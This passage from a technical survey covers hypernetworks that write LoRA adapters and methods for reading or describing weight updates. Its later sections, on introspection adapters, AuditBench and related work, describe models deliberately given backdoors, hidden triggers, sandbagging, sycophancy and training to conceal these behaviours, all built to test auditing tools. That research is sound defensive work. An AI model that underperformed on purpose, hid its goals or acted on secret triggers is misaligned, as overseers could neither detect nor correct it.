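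KL( p(y | x, c; θ) ‖ p(y | x; θ + H(c)) ),

where θ stands for the frozen model's weights and KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The hypernetwork doesn't read the document as text. The target model reads it first, and the hypernetwork receives the target's activations at every layer and writes an update for that layer. So activations go in and a weight update comes out, with an outside network of 309 million weights in between.

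Charakorn and colleagues tested the method on 100 reading-comprehension questions, using a model with about 2 billion weights. Scores are relative to the same model's score with the passage in its prompt.

| Method | Relative score | Time per passage |
|---|---|---|
| Context distillation on the test question itself | 98.8% | 9 seconds |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 86.6% | 0.09 seconds |
| Context distillation on 100 generated questions | 65.0% | 631 seconds |
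| Context distillation on 20 generated questions | 50.6% | 129 seconds |

The top row is more an upper bound than a competing method, because in practice nobody knows the question in advance. Doc-to-LoRA easily beats the realistic versions here, but on one set of longer documents it scored about 48%, while distillation on 25 generated questions reached 53%. Charakorn and colleagues also expect distillation to overtake it given hundreds or thousands of questions per document. The times exclude training the hypernetwork. Sakana AI's *Instant LLM Updates with Doc-to-LoRA and Text-to-LoRA* explains that the developer does this training once, which spreads the compute over every later document.

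The learned mapping generalizes well beyond its training data. After training on texts of at most 256 tokens, a simplified version could store a four-digit number hidden in a text of 40,000 tokens, five times the language model's context length. In another test, the hypernetwork received activations from a model that handles images as well as text. With the resulting adapters, a text-only model chose the correct label for a photograph from ten options 75% of the time, even though neither that model nor the hypernetwork had been trained on images.

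*Internalizer* (2026) scaled the method up, writing adapters for a model with 284 billion weights. With an adapter made from an unseen document, the model correctly predicted 84.9% of the document's tokens, given the true text before each one. Without the adapter it predicted about 63% correctly, so the adapter removed more than half of the errors. In *vSFT* (2026), an agent uses a hypernetwork to repeatedly change its own weights in response to spoken-style corrections from a supervisor.

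### Hypernetworks that write themselves

A hypernetwork applied to its own weights has the same size problem that Chang and Lipson encountered. *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues, 2025) solves it in much the same way, with fixed random numbers, but puts them in the final layer.

The hypernetwork evolves without gradient descent. It takes in a graph of a network's architecture, with a learned vector for each part, and outputs weights. One branch generates a controller for a simulated cart, spacecraft or robot, and whether the hypernetwork survives depends on the controller's score. The other branch takes in the graph of the hypernetwork itself and generates random changes to its weights. To make an offspring, a program copies the parent exactly and adds those changes, scaled by a mutation rate that the parent also outputs.

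Each offspring starts as an exact copy of its parent, so a parent that outputs no changes reproduces perfectly. This is another form of the zero solution, but it preserves a working network instead of an empty one. Lineages can get stuck there, so Pedersen and colleagues add a little noise to every offspring, which lets a mutation rate that has fallen to zero rise again.

The populations never reach an exact fixed point. They settle into clusters of near-copies around a good solution, and spread out again when it stops working. In the cart task of balancing a pole, the experimenters reversed the controls after 600 generations and restored them after 1,000. Differences within the population peaked early and soon after each switch, and in all ten runs the best individuals returned to a perfect score both times. None of the five other evolutionary algorithms did so consistently. But those algorithms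 mutated the controller directly, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from self-generated mutations and how much from evolving a generator of controllers.

With a four-legged robot, the populations first got stuck on standing still, which earns about 1,000 points. Each run that learned to walk soon lost much of its variety. Scores passed 2,000 but stayed well below the maximum of about 4,000. Larger controllers would take a lot of compute, because the branch that writes changes has to be big enough for the largest layer in the rest of the hypernetwork.

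### Writing weights and explaining them

The results above show that hypernetworks can produce useful adapters for tasks and documents they have never seen, so at least some useful weights must follow learnable patterns. In *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas*, Mansuri, Zachariah and Kojaku (2026) found such regularities in the adapters that Doc-to-LoRA generates. They ran physics papers through Doc-to-LoRA, averaged the adapters for each field, and asked the language model to name the field with the averaged adapter mounted. A panel of language models accepted 73.3% of the names, and none of the names for randomly assembled groups of papers. With an adapter halfway between those for an Italian cheese pasta and a Japanese noodle soup, the model described udon in a creamy Parmesan sauce.

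Some of this order comes from the hypernetwork, though. Doc-to-LoRA always writes the same A and B for the same document, and it writes all its adapters in one consistent format, which is why averaging them makes sense. Huang and colleagues found that separately trained adapters have no such common format. The format also differs between base models. Not every hypernetwork produces this order, either. When Mansuri and colleagues gave the physics papers to Text-to-LoRA, the adapted model produced a few unrelated field names, such as "Social psychology", whatever the input. Text-to-LoRA had been trained on task descriptions, so papers were an unfair test, but the result shows that a hypernetwork can write effective adapters without storing much of the text it received.

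These hypernetworks map text to weights, so none of them can describe what an adapter does. An auditor needs the reverse mapping, from weights to text. Inverting a hypernetwork would help only with adapters it could have generated, and fine-tuning can easily produce others. Recovering text from adapters in general requires a model trained for that purpose.

A network that perfectly recovers the text stored in an adapter can still miss the adapter's effects. Charakorn and colleagues gave Doc-to-LoRA the sentence "You are a useful assistant" and then asked the adapted model reading-comprehension questions without the passages. It scored 0.096, compared with 0.201 for the unadapted model with the sentence in its prompt and 0.211 for ordinary context distillation. They suspect that the hypernetwork learned to rely on a pattern in its training data, where every question was about the stored text.

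## Predicting a network's properties from its weights

Single numbers and labels are the easiest descriptions to predict from a network's weights. Researchers train many networks, record a property of each one, such as its accuracy or the kind of images in its training set, and then train a separate model to predict that property from the weights. This is weight-space learning, in which each trained network is one example. In all the work described here, the model reads other networks' weights rather than its own, and it can predict only the property it was trained to predict.

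### Collections of small networks

In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) trained about 120,000 small image classifiers on four image datasets. All had the same design, with 4,970 weights, but their training settings varied at random, so they ranged from useless to fairly good. The reader had to predict each network's accuracy on new images from its weights, without running it.

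The best input was a summary of the weights. For each of the four layers, Unterthiner and colleagues calculated the mean, variance and five percentiles of the weights, and did the same for the biases (constants that the units add to their sums). With these 56 numbers, a reader built from decision trees explained 98.4% of the variation in accuracy among networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. It explained 97.0% when given all 4,970 weights.

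The task was easier than these scores suggest, because many of the networks had learned nothing and stayed near 10% accuracy, which is chance for ten classes. Among the CIFAR-10 networks trained with two of the three algorithms, the largest bias in the last layer was enough to identify the failures, since it was below 0.1 in every failed network and above 0.1 in all the others. Still, the reader had learned something more general, because its ranking of networks trained on a different set of images had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.80 with the true ranking, where 1 is perfect and 0 is random. On much larger networks of another design, the correlation fell to between 0.28 and 0.59.

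Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying the Classifier*, tried to predict how a network had been trained from its weights. They trained 16,000 classifiers with roughly 20,000 to 390,000 weights each, and saved each one at 20 points during training. Their reader could identify the training images, the training algorithm and the method for choosing the random starting weights with fairly high accuracy, but was barely able to predict how many images the network had processed per training step. Much could still be predicted from only 5,000 consecutive weights from a random place in the network, about 5% of the total. The method for choosing the starting weights was easier to identify from such a fragment than the training images were, so some of the properties that are easiest to predict from weights have little to do with what the network learned.

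Both teams needed a label for every network. Konstantin Schürholt and colleagues (2021) introduced self-supervised training, which needs no labels. In their later versions, an autoencoder compresses a network's weights into a short vector and learns by reconstructing the weights from it. A simple predictor can then read properties from the vector, and the half of the autoencoder that reconstructs weights can produce starting weights for new networks. *WeightCLIP* (2026) extends this autoencoder by using information about the training data to organize the vectors, so that similar datasets can guide a search for models.

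### Different weights, same function

The main obstacle to reading weights is symmetry, meaning that some changes to the weights don't change the function the network computes. Even a network with one input, two hidden units and one output has such symmetries. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by its incoming weight, replaces the product with 0 if it is negative, and multiplies the result by its outgoing weight.

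| Network | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Output for 1 | Output for −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, −1 | 3, 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Both units swapped | −1, 2 | 5, 3 | 6 | 5 |
| First unit rescaled | 4, −1 | 1.5, 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Only the incoming weights swapped | −1, 2 | 3, 5 | 10 | 3 |

Swapping two hidden units, or doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones, changes the list of weights but not the output for any input. Each of the three convolutional layers in Unterthiner and colleagues' classifiers has 16 filters, which can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways. Each network therefore has about 10⁴⁰ equivalent arrangements, and rescaling adds infinitely many more.

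The network in the last row of the table shows the opposite problem. Each of its layers contains the same numbers as the original's, so the layer statistics are the same, but it computes a different function. Statistics like Unterthiner and colleagues' usefully ignore the order of the units, but they also ignore which weights belong together. Atkinson tested whether the reader of image classifiers described earlier had the same weakness by reordering the units in a layer without moving the weights attached to them, which scrambles the function but preserves the statistics. The reader's accuracy fell but stayed well above chance, so it was relying partly on the statistics and partly on how the units connect.

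### Four remedies

Data augmentation adds reordered copies of each network to the reader's training set without changing the reader itself. With up to 400 copies per network, Atkinson's reader put the correct class among its top ten guesses 86.2% of the time, compared with 47% without the copies. The method is simple, but the copies cover only a tiny fraction of the possible orders, and the reader has to learn the symmetry from examples.

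Another approach is to build the symmetry into the reader. For the small network above, a reader could multiply each unit's incoming weight by its outgoing weight and add the two products. The original network gives 2 × 3 + (−1) × 5 = 1, as do the swapped and rescaled versions, while the scrambled network gives 7. Navon and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues (both 2023) designed readers that also treat all the units in a layer alike. Their layers are permutation-equivariant, meaning that reordering the target's units reorders the layer's results in the same way. A final averaging step can then remove the order. These readers handle every reordering exactly, without extra examples, but each type of target needs its own careful design, and the original versions did not cover rescaling. According to *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, later ones do, and Zhou and colleagues have since extended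 the approach to transformers.

Graph-based readers, by Lim and colleagues and Kofinas and colleagues (both 2024), represent the target as a graph, in which each unit is a point labeled with its bias and each connection is a line labeled with its weight. A graph neural network passes information along the lines, and its result doesn't depend on the order in which the points are listed. One reader can therefore process targets with different designs, though Atkinson notes that graph-based readers tend to be slow and need a lot of memory.

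Probing avoids the problem of unit ordering by running the target network. The experimenter trains artificial inputs together with the reader, which receives the target's responses to them instead of its weights. Two networks that compute the same function respond identically, however their units are ordered. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) studies when such responses identify the function. But probing a whole network is a form of behavioural testing, so it loses part of the advantage of reading weights.

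For large targets, researchers probe a single layer. They multiply one weight matrix W by a thin matrix U of learned vectors and give the reader the product WU. If U has fewer columns than W, different weight matrices can give the same WU. *What Linear Probes Miss* (2026) adds products such as WᵀWU to recover some of the lost information.

### Subtracting the common starting point

Most public models are fine-tuned versions of a few well-known ones. Fine-tuned models usually stay close to their common starting point, so their units are probably still in the same order, and reordering matters much less. But their shared weights hide the small differences between them. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Reference Matters*, subtracted the starting weights and gave the reader the resulting weight update. For each class of images, the reader had to predict whether the model had seen that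 class in fine-tuning.

| Starting network | Layer statistics | Probing the weights | Probing the update | Probing with a learned reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 65.8% | 91.1% | 96.8% | 97.3% |
| Vision transformer, trained with labels | 52.4% | 92.4% | 95.9% | 96.5% |
| Vision transformer, MAE | 50.5% | 81.2% | 83.8% | 85.2% |
| Vision transformer, DINO | 50.5% | 77.9% | 77.9% | 79.1% |

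The statistics that predicted accuracy so well do little better than chance on the transformers. Subtracting the starting weights helps in three of the four cases, whereas subtracting a random matrix of the same magnitude makes little difference. In the last column, the subtracted matrix is itself trained, starting from the average of the fine-tuned models. This version doesn't require the original weights, only a group of models with the same origin. Such groups can be found from the weights alone. A standard clustering algorithm sorted all 2,988 vision transformers into their three families without a mistake.

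### Reading LoRA adapters

A LoRA adapter is already a weight update, so there is nothing to subtract, but the non-uniqueness of B and A is a symmetry of its own. For any invertible r × r matrix G,

BA = (BG)(G⁻¹A),

because G and its inverse cancel. If the rank is 1, G is just a number. Take B to be the column (2, 4) and A the row (1, 3). Doubling B and halving A gives (4, 8) and (0.5, 1.5), and both pairs produce the update

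[2 6; 4 12].

At higher ranks, G can also mix the columns of B, so two adapters with the same effect may look unrelated.

Putterman and colleagues built a reader, GLNet, whose layers respect this symmetry. In W2T (short for "weight-to-token"), Han and colleagues instead convert each adapter to a standard form, after which an ordinary transformer can read it. The conversion starts with a QR decomposition, which splits a matrix into perpendicular directions of length 1 (Q) and the coefficients needed to rebuild the matrix from them (R):

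B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A.

The update is then Q_B M Q_Aᵀ, where M = R_B R_Aᵀ has only r rows and r columns. A singular value decomposition (SVD) splits M into UΣVᵀ, where Σ is a diagonal matrix of strengths, called singular values. Multiplying U by Q_B and V by Q_A gives the decomposition of the full update,

BA = (Q_B U) Σ (Q_A V)ᵀ.

W2T decomposes the update into r components, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. In the rank-1 example, both pairs have the input direction (0.32, 0.95), the output direction (0.45, 0.89) and a strength of 14.1. Flipping the signs of both directions leaves the update unchanged, so W2T also fixes a sign convention. Working with the small matrix M makes the conversion about 93 times as fast as decomposing the full update. The transformer then receives each component as a token.

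Han and colleagues compared W2T with GLNet and with three ordinary readers that take A and B as they are. In one test, the readers had to predict the accuracy of 10,000 adapters for a language model with 3 billion weights, all trained on the same science questions with different settings. In another, they had to predict 40 attributes, such as grey hair, from 10,177 image-model adapters, each trained on 21 photographs of one celebrity. The table gives the probability that the reader ranks an adapter with an attribute above one without it (chance is 50%). For retrieval, the readers trained on science questions had to find adapters for the same task in a mixed collection, and were scored out of 100.

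| Reader | Average error in predicted accuracy | Celebrity attributes | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary reader in each test | 0.77 points | 60.7% | 27.8 |
| GLNet | 0.43 points | 89.5% | 44.0 |
| W2T | 0.32 points | 89.6% | 65.7 |

Most of the improvement on the celebrity adapters comes from dealing with the symmetry, since GLNet and W2T do about equally well, and W2T without the conversion does roughly as well as the ordinary readers. The accuracy result may be partly due to a shortcut. Learning rates varied up to sixtyfold between adapters, which probably affects the size of the updates, so W2T could be estimating how strongly each adapter was trained. W2T also recovered much less from adapters trained on a single short text, which contain little information, and scored 61.3% at identifying the emotion in the text.

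### A hundred thousand image adapters

Duszenko and Bielak (2025), in *Towards weight-space interpretation of Low-Rank Adapters for Diffusion Models*, released 100,000 adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Each has rank 1, contains 99,648 numbers, and comes from fine-tuning on 4 to 15 pictures of something specific, such as one breed of dog. The reader network predicted which of ten broad categories the pictures belonged to. Given the full list of numbers, its accuracy was 15.6% with a collection of 1,000 adapters, 65.8% with 10,000 and 93.3% with 50,000. They did not test prediction on the full 100,000 because such long inputs need too much computation.

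A reader can manage with far fewer of those examples if it is given the right part of the adapter. With the smallest collection, a reader given only the best single layer reached 97.0%. That layer is in the cross-attention, where the text prompt influences the image. Most of the layers that relate parts of the image to one another gave results near chance. With 50,000 adapters, five statistics calculated over the whole adapter gave 93.2%, but the same statistics calculated for each layer separately gave only 63.7%. This is puzzling, because the per-layer statistics contain nearly all the information in the whole-adapter statistics and more.

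Duszenko and Bielak also tried to detect harmful adapters. They trained 160 adapters, half on sexually explicit anime and manga pictures and half on ordinary subjects, and their best reader was right 98.1% of the time. This is weak evidence for a general detector because the test set had only 32 adapters, the experimenters picked the layer that did best in evaluation, and the reader may have learned to separate drawings from photographs.

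### Turning weights back into source code

A program is a much more detailed description than a label. RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to what a transformer can compute, and a compiler called Tracr turns RASP programs into transformer weights. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) used Tracr to generate a large dataset of random programs and their weights, then trained another transformer to recover the programs from the weights. This decompiler reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its programs did the same thing as the original. The second figure is higher partly because programs have symmetries too. For example, two lines that don't depend on each other can go in either order.

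The compiled weights are unusually easy to read because they are mostly zeros, with the other values in regular patterns, whereas trained weights look almost random. The decompiler had about a thousand times as many weights as the transformers it read, a ratio that would make it useless for large models. A RASP program resembles low-level machine code, so a long one would be hard for a person to understand.

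*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) recovers programs from trained transformers using a fixed procedure instead of a trained reader. A GPT-2-style transformer can be translated exactly into a program in a variant of RASP if its normalization layers are treated as linear. The procedure found short, readable programs in some small models trained on formal problems.

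### How much of a network the readers see

Readers have been able to handle larger targets mainly by reading a smaller part of them.

| Recovered property | Size of the target | What the reader receives |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4,970 weights | 56 statistics |
| Training settings | 20,000–390,000 weights | All the weights, or 5,000 of them |
| Class an image classifier recognizes | 1.2 million weights | The 400,000 retrained weights, compressed |
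| Classes seen in fine-tuning | About 86 million weights (vision transformers) | Responses from one layer |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 3 billion weights | A rank-8 adapter |

Given thousands of labelled networks of the same kind, a reader can thus recover a network's accuracy, its training settings and the broad subject of its training data. For models with billions of weights, the evidence covers only what an adapter added, not what the base model already contained. A reader can also fail on networks that differ slightly from its training examples. When Atkinson tested the image-classifier reader on networks trained to recognize two classes instead of one, both classes were among its top ten predictions only 8.1% of the time.

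Auditors have no labelled examples of unknown faults. Some researchers therefore examine the singular values of a weight update without training a reader. Others use language models as readers, because these can answer questions that don't have a fixed list of labels.

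## Adding a weight update to the model that describes it

To answer questions about a weight update, a language model needs some way to take in the update. Mounting adds the update to the model's own weights instead of giving the model the update's values as input.

### Running with the change

For the numbers to fit, the reader and the fine-tuned model must come from the same base model. Researchers usually train a second LoRA adapter to do the describing, and can then attach it to any fine-tuned version of that base model. With both changes in place, each layer computes

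h = W₀x + ΔWx + B′A′x,

where W₀ holds the base model's weights, ΔW is the update under study and B′A′ is the describing adapter. Because the terms simply add up, their order makes no difference. If a weight is 2 in the base model, fine-tuning adds 0.3 and the describing adapter subtracts 0.1, the result is 2.2 either way.

Goel and colleagues point out that the method can be described in two equivalent ways. Either the describing adapter makes a fine-tuned model report on itself, or the experimenter adds a weight update to a reader made of the base model and the describing adapter. In both cases, the network that answers contains both the update and the describing adapter, so the adapter could disturb the behaviour it should report.

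The describing adapter also has no direct access to the update. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* that at each layer the adapter acts on the input x, not on ΔWx. It can detect the update only through how the altered earlier layers have changed x.

### One adapter for many models

Training requires many fine-tuned models whose changes the experimenter already knows. Write M for the base model, ΔWᵢ for the update of model number i, qᵢ for a question about it and yᵢ for the correct answer. A single describing adapter D has to work for all n models, and training minimizes

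L(D) = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | qᵢ; M ⊕ ΔWᵢ ⊕ D),

where ⊕ means adding a change to the weights. The loss is small when the altered models give the correct answers a high probability.

To create an update about Harry Potter, for example, the experimenter instructs a separate language model to be a big fan of Harry Potter and has it answer 270 general questions with references to the books. Fine-tuning the base model on these responses produces the update. The experimenter then freezes the update, loads it together with the describing adapter, and asks "What topic have you been trained on?", to which the correct answer is "Harry Potter".

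If the model gives "Harry" a probability of 0.02, and "Potter" a probability of 0.9 after "Harry", the loss for this example is −ln 0.02 − ln 0.9, or about 4.0. A gradient step then changes only the describing adapter to make the answer more likely. The next example has the same question but a different update and a different answer. An adapter that always answered "Harry Potter" would be wrong for nearly every model, so the adapter can do well only by using the mounted update's effect on the network.

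### Hidden topics and news headlines

Goel and colleagues call their method Diff Interpretation Tuning. They made 4,760 rank-1 updates, each with its own hidden topic. They trained the describing adapter on 4,660 of them and tested it on the other 100. The topics appeared in the output only when the prompt contained a secret trigger. A judge model scored the adapter's guesses from 1 (hardly related) to 5 (nearly identical).

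| Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the fine-tuned model for its topic | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| Guessing from its answers to 20 ordinary questions | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| The same 20 questions with the trigger | 4.73 | 4.62 |
| Asking with the describing adapter attached | 4.76 | 4.82 |

So the describing adapter does about as well as an auditor who already has the trigger. With Qwen3-4B, 87 of the 100 guesses received the top score. Partly correct guesses received partial credit, such as a 3 for "Jazz Education" when the answer was "Jazz Documentaries" and a 2 for "Looping" when it was "The Möbius Strip". Goel and colleagues also let an agent built on GPT-5.1 question both the original and the fine-tuned model. The agent did worse than the 20 fixed questions, and raising its limit from 20 queries to 100 barely helped.

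The adapter needs hundreds of training examples. It scored 2.32 when trained on 36 updates, 4.17 on 291, and 4.73 on 1,165, after which more data made little difference. Each update for Qwen3-4B cost under two cents in rented computing time, so the whole set cost less than $80.

An adapter trained only on rank-1 updates also worked on updates of rank 2 to 64, scoring between 4.5 and 4.9. On full fine-tuning updates, it scored 4.58 with Gemma3-4B but only 2.75 with Qwen3-4B. The fully fine-tuned Qwen models also showed their topics less readily when asked a single question with the trigger, so there may have been less for the adapter to detect.

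In a second task, each update came from training on 100 invented news stories that expanded on one headline, and the adapter had to recover the headline. It scored 4.22 with Qwen and 4.56 with Gemma. Asking the fine-tuned model for a news story and summarizing the result scored 3.65 and 4.11, which makes the adapter's results less impressive.

Neither adapter worked on the other's task. With Qwen, the headline adapter scored 1.22 on hidden topics and the topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines, even after another model had put the answers into the right format. So neither had learned to describe weight updates in general. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the small, uniform training sets.

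They also trained an adapter to report the trigger's three digits instead of the topic. It got none of the 100 test cases right with any of the five models they tried, which is no better than chance. They suggest that the trigger is harder to recover because the model only has to recognize it. A network can reveal a topic by doing some version of what fine-tuning taught it to do, but to reveal a trigger it has to work backwards from a detector to the input that sets it off, which is like recovering a password from its scrambled form.

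### A wider range of behaviours

Shenoy and colleagues took on the transfer problem with larger models, more varied training and an extra training stage. Most of their experiments use Llama 3.3 70B, which has 70 billion weights. They fine-tuned it to produce test models in eight categories:

| Category | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools in any context |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds made-up times |
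| Backdoors | 100 | Introduces errors only when asked to fix spelling |
| Rules of thumb | 98 | Always picks the cheapest home |
| Harmful role-play | 100 | Plays down fire risks |
| Benign role-play | 100 | Acts as a safety-minded medical expert |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 28 | Answers maths questions correctly only with a password |
| Obscured harmful behaviour | 56 | Builds unhealthy dependence, among harmless quirks |

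The describing adapter, called an introspection adapter, first learns the correct descriptions as shown above. But an adapter trained this way often reports behaviours that the model doesn't have. To reduce these false reports, Shenoy and colleagues hold out a tenth of the behaviours, have the adapter describe the models with those behaviours, and have a language model score each report from 1 to 10.

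The scoring guide gives the example of a model that withholds information from users who might harm animals. A report that the model brings up animal welfare on every subject gets a 9. A report that it tries to be helpful and accurate gets a 3, because it would be true of almost any chatbot. The experimenters then form pairs of a good report y⁺ and a worse one y⁻, adding the true description as a good report and descriptions of unrelated behaviours as bad ones. Training on such pairs, a technique called direct preference optimization (DPO), minimizes

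−log σ( β [ log p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺) − log p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻) ] ).

Here p is the probability the model now assigns to a report, p₀ is the probability it assigned before this stage, and β sets the strength of the training. The loss falls when the good report gains probability relative to the bad one. Of two adapters trained on the same data, the one with this extra stage gave more correct reports in every category.

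Shenoy and colleagues report that model size matters even more. They measure success as the share of answers to a fixed set of direct questions that describe the implanted behaviour. On new behaviours from the training categories, this share rose from 37.7% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights to the 77.3% given above for the one with 14 billion.

Training on more categories also helps, but less on unfamiliar models. With the 14-billion-parameter model, training on seven categories instead of one raised the share from 20.5% to 64.4% on new behaviours of the familiar kinds. On AuditBench, a separate collection of test models, the share rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five and then stopped improving. The number of models per category mattered much less. With Llama, training on 40% of the models worked as well on AuditBench as training on all of them.

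### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a shared test for auditing methods. They chose 14 behaviours that a developer would want to know about, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They implanted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, by fine-tuning on example conversations or on synthetic documents. They then used two kinds of training to teach the resulting models not to reveal their behaviour, applying each kind to a separate copy of every model, which makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 test models.

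The last step was necessary because many of the models' answers would otherwise have revealed their behaviour. Before this step, models trained on conversations revealed it in about 9% of their answers to test questions, and models trained on documents in about 51%. The more effective kind of training used in this step reduced these figures to about 1% and 2%.

The investigator is a language model that talks to a test model, uses whatever auditing tool the experimenters provide, and submits up to ten guesses. A run succeeds if any guess matches the implanted behaviour, and the investigator gets 16 runs per model with each tool. Using conversation alone, it succeeded about 37% of the time. Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 set-ups and got the best results, just over 50%, when another model wrote a wide variety of prompts for the investigator to try. Tools that examine a model's internals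 helped less, and mainly with the easier targets.

The investigator succeeded in 59% of runs with an introspection adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with an activation oracle, the best tool that examines a model's internals. The adapter could have helped more, because when it was questioned directly, without an investigator, it gave at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

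Sheshadri and colleagues found the same kind of loss with other tools. Investigators often used a good tool only five to ten times before going back to conversation, and they struggled to tell correct evidence from false leads. The figure of 50 also overstates how useful the adapter is, because one correct report among many wrong ones is of little use to an auditor who can't tell which one is correct.

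Memorization explains part of the weakness on unfamiliar models. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) trained an introspection adapter for Qwen3-14B on 520 fine-tuned models and found that it had nearly memorized them after 300 training steps, or about 18 exposures to each model. Its AuditBench results peaked at that point and then declined slightly.

Their remedy creates extra training models without any extra fine-tuning. They average the weights of two fine-tuned models,

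θ = λθᵢ + (1 − λ)θⱼ,

with λ between 0 and 1, and train the adapter to describe both behaviours at once. This works because models fine-tuned from the same base can usually be blended into one that shows some of each behaviour. The share of correct reports on AuditBench rose by 4.7 percentage points, or from roughly 15% to 20%. On the hardest quarter of the models, it rose by only 0.36 points. The ordinary adapter had barely improved on having no adapter there, probably because those models were too unlike the training set. Averaging can't fix that, since it only recombines behaviours the training set already has.

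### What the reports leave out

The adapter has a harder task when a model has many behaviours that all serve one purpose. Developers often train chatbots with a "reward model" that scores their answers, and earlier researchers had trained a "reward-model sycophant" with 52 habits that exploit the biases of such a model. Over 100 questions, the sycophant reported 16 of these habits with the introspection adapter of Shenoy and colleagues, and two without it. Even with the adapter, it never reported that it was trying to get high scores. One likely reason is that each of the adapter's training labels described what a model did, and none connected several habits to a common aim.

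The UK AI Security Institute built two sandbagging models that ten earlier detection methods failed to identify reliably. With the introspection adapter attached, 33.0% of their answers described the model as sandbagging in some way, compared with 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models that do not sandbag. The difference is encouraging but too small to help an auditor much, because if one model in ten sandbagged, fewer than a fifth of such answers would come from a model that does.

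The claims were also wrong in their details. A typical one was that the model would answer questions about current events incorrectly unless given a password, which follows the pattern of the sandbagging examples in the adapter's training set. Shenoy and colleagues add that they had no harmless models to use as a control, and that the two models may share some irrelevant feature with those examples.

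In another test, they applied the adapter to nine models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. Another model condensed the reports into five guesses, and one of the guesses was right in 57.8% of runs. The reports described the models' failure to refuse but never mentioned the cipher that triggered it, a limitation also seen with Goel and colleagues' triggers.

Introspection adapters are much less likely to report a behaviour that was already in the base model. Shenoy and colleagues took two AuditBench models, treated each as a base model, and trained a new adapter on fine-tuned versions of it. The adapters were never trained to report the original hidden behaviour, but they reported it in 8% and 10% of answers. When an update added the same behaviours after the adapter was trained, the rates were 22% and 26%.

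It is surprising that the lower figures are above zero, because training doesn't teach the adapter to mention a behaviour that every training model shares. They are still low, and Shenoy and colleagues warn that an adapter attached to an unaltered base model mostly reports behaviours from its training set that the model doesn't have. The method is therefore much less useful for auditing a new base model than for checking a fine-tuned version.

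### Changes that nobody implanted

All of these tests use models with behaviours that researchers implanted, and such models may be easier to read than ordinary ones. Yoshida and colleagues instead collected 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, a public library of models, whose makers mostly weren't trying to change their safety. They gave each model and its base model 1,523 prompts from safety tests, and a language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for compliance with harmful requests. The labels were the changes in average score between the two models in each of 13 categories, such as violence or cyberattacks. For example, if fine-tuning raised a model's average on cyberattacks from 1.4 to 2.1, the correct report would be that the model had become riskier in that category.

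Adapters trained on these labels also worked on fine-tuned models and safety categories that were absent from their training. The task is closer to what a developer needs, but it is easier in one respect because each question names the category, so the adapter doesn't have to identify it.

Yoshida and colleagues also built an adapter that receives the base weights' output, W₀x, and the update's output, ΔWx, as separate inputs. It generally did better than the standard adapter. The update's output reaches the next layer only after the adapter has processed it, so the method lies somewhere between adding the update to the model's weights and supplying it to the model as input, which is what *LoRAcles* does.

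### Reading without a hint

In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) got far lower success rates with much the same setup. They trained all 14 billion weights of a Qwen3 model as the reader instead of adding an adapter. Half of the 17,184 training updates taught the model one fact each, mostly from science and mathematics, and the other half taught it one behaviour each. They did not give the reader any of the examples that had produced the updates.

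Two precautions make it harder for the reader to succeed by guessing. First, the questions come from a fixed pool of 224 and are chosen independently of the update, so they contain no hint of its subject. Second, a quarter of the training examples are controls. In half of these, the experimenters add an update made up entirely of zeros, and in the other half they add random numbers. The correct answer in both cases is that there is nothing to report.

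In the test, the reader had 100 attempts to describe each of 100 new facts and 100 new behaviours. At least one attempt succeeded for 2 of the facts and 16 of the behaviours. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one would succeed for 63% of the updates. For most updates, the reader's chance of success per attempt must therefore be far below 1%.

The missing information was not the model's failure to learn. Chen and colleagues kept only facts that the model could not answer before fine-tuning and could answer afterwards, and screened the behaviours in a similar way. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in the task and the scoring:

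| | Goel and colleagues | Shenoy and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reader must name | A topic | A behaviour | A fact or a behaviour |
| What counts as correct | Partial credit from 1 to 5 | The same specific type of behaviour | The complete statement, with every necessary detail |
| Examples per update | 270 | Usually hundreds or thousands | 8 |

The scoring alone makes a large difference. Shenoy and colleagues' judge accepts "I have issues with response length" as a description of a model that gives very long answers. Chen and colleagues' judge rejects a fact if its subject or any necessary condition is missing. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned in steps a fiftieth the size of Goel and colleagues', which probably left fainter traces. Some of Shenoy and colleagues' training questions included a description of the task in which the behaviour appears. Nobody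 has run the three methods on the same updates, so it isn't clear how much each difference contributes.

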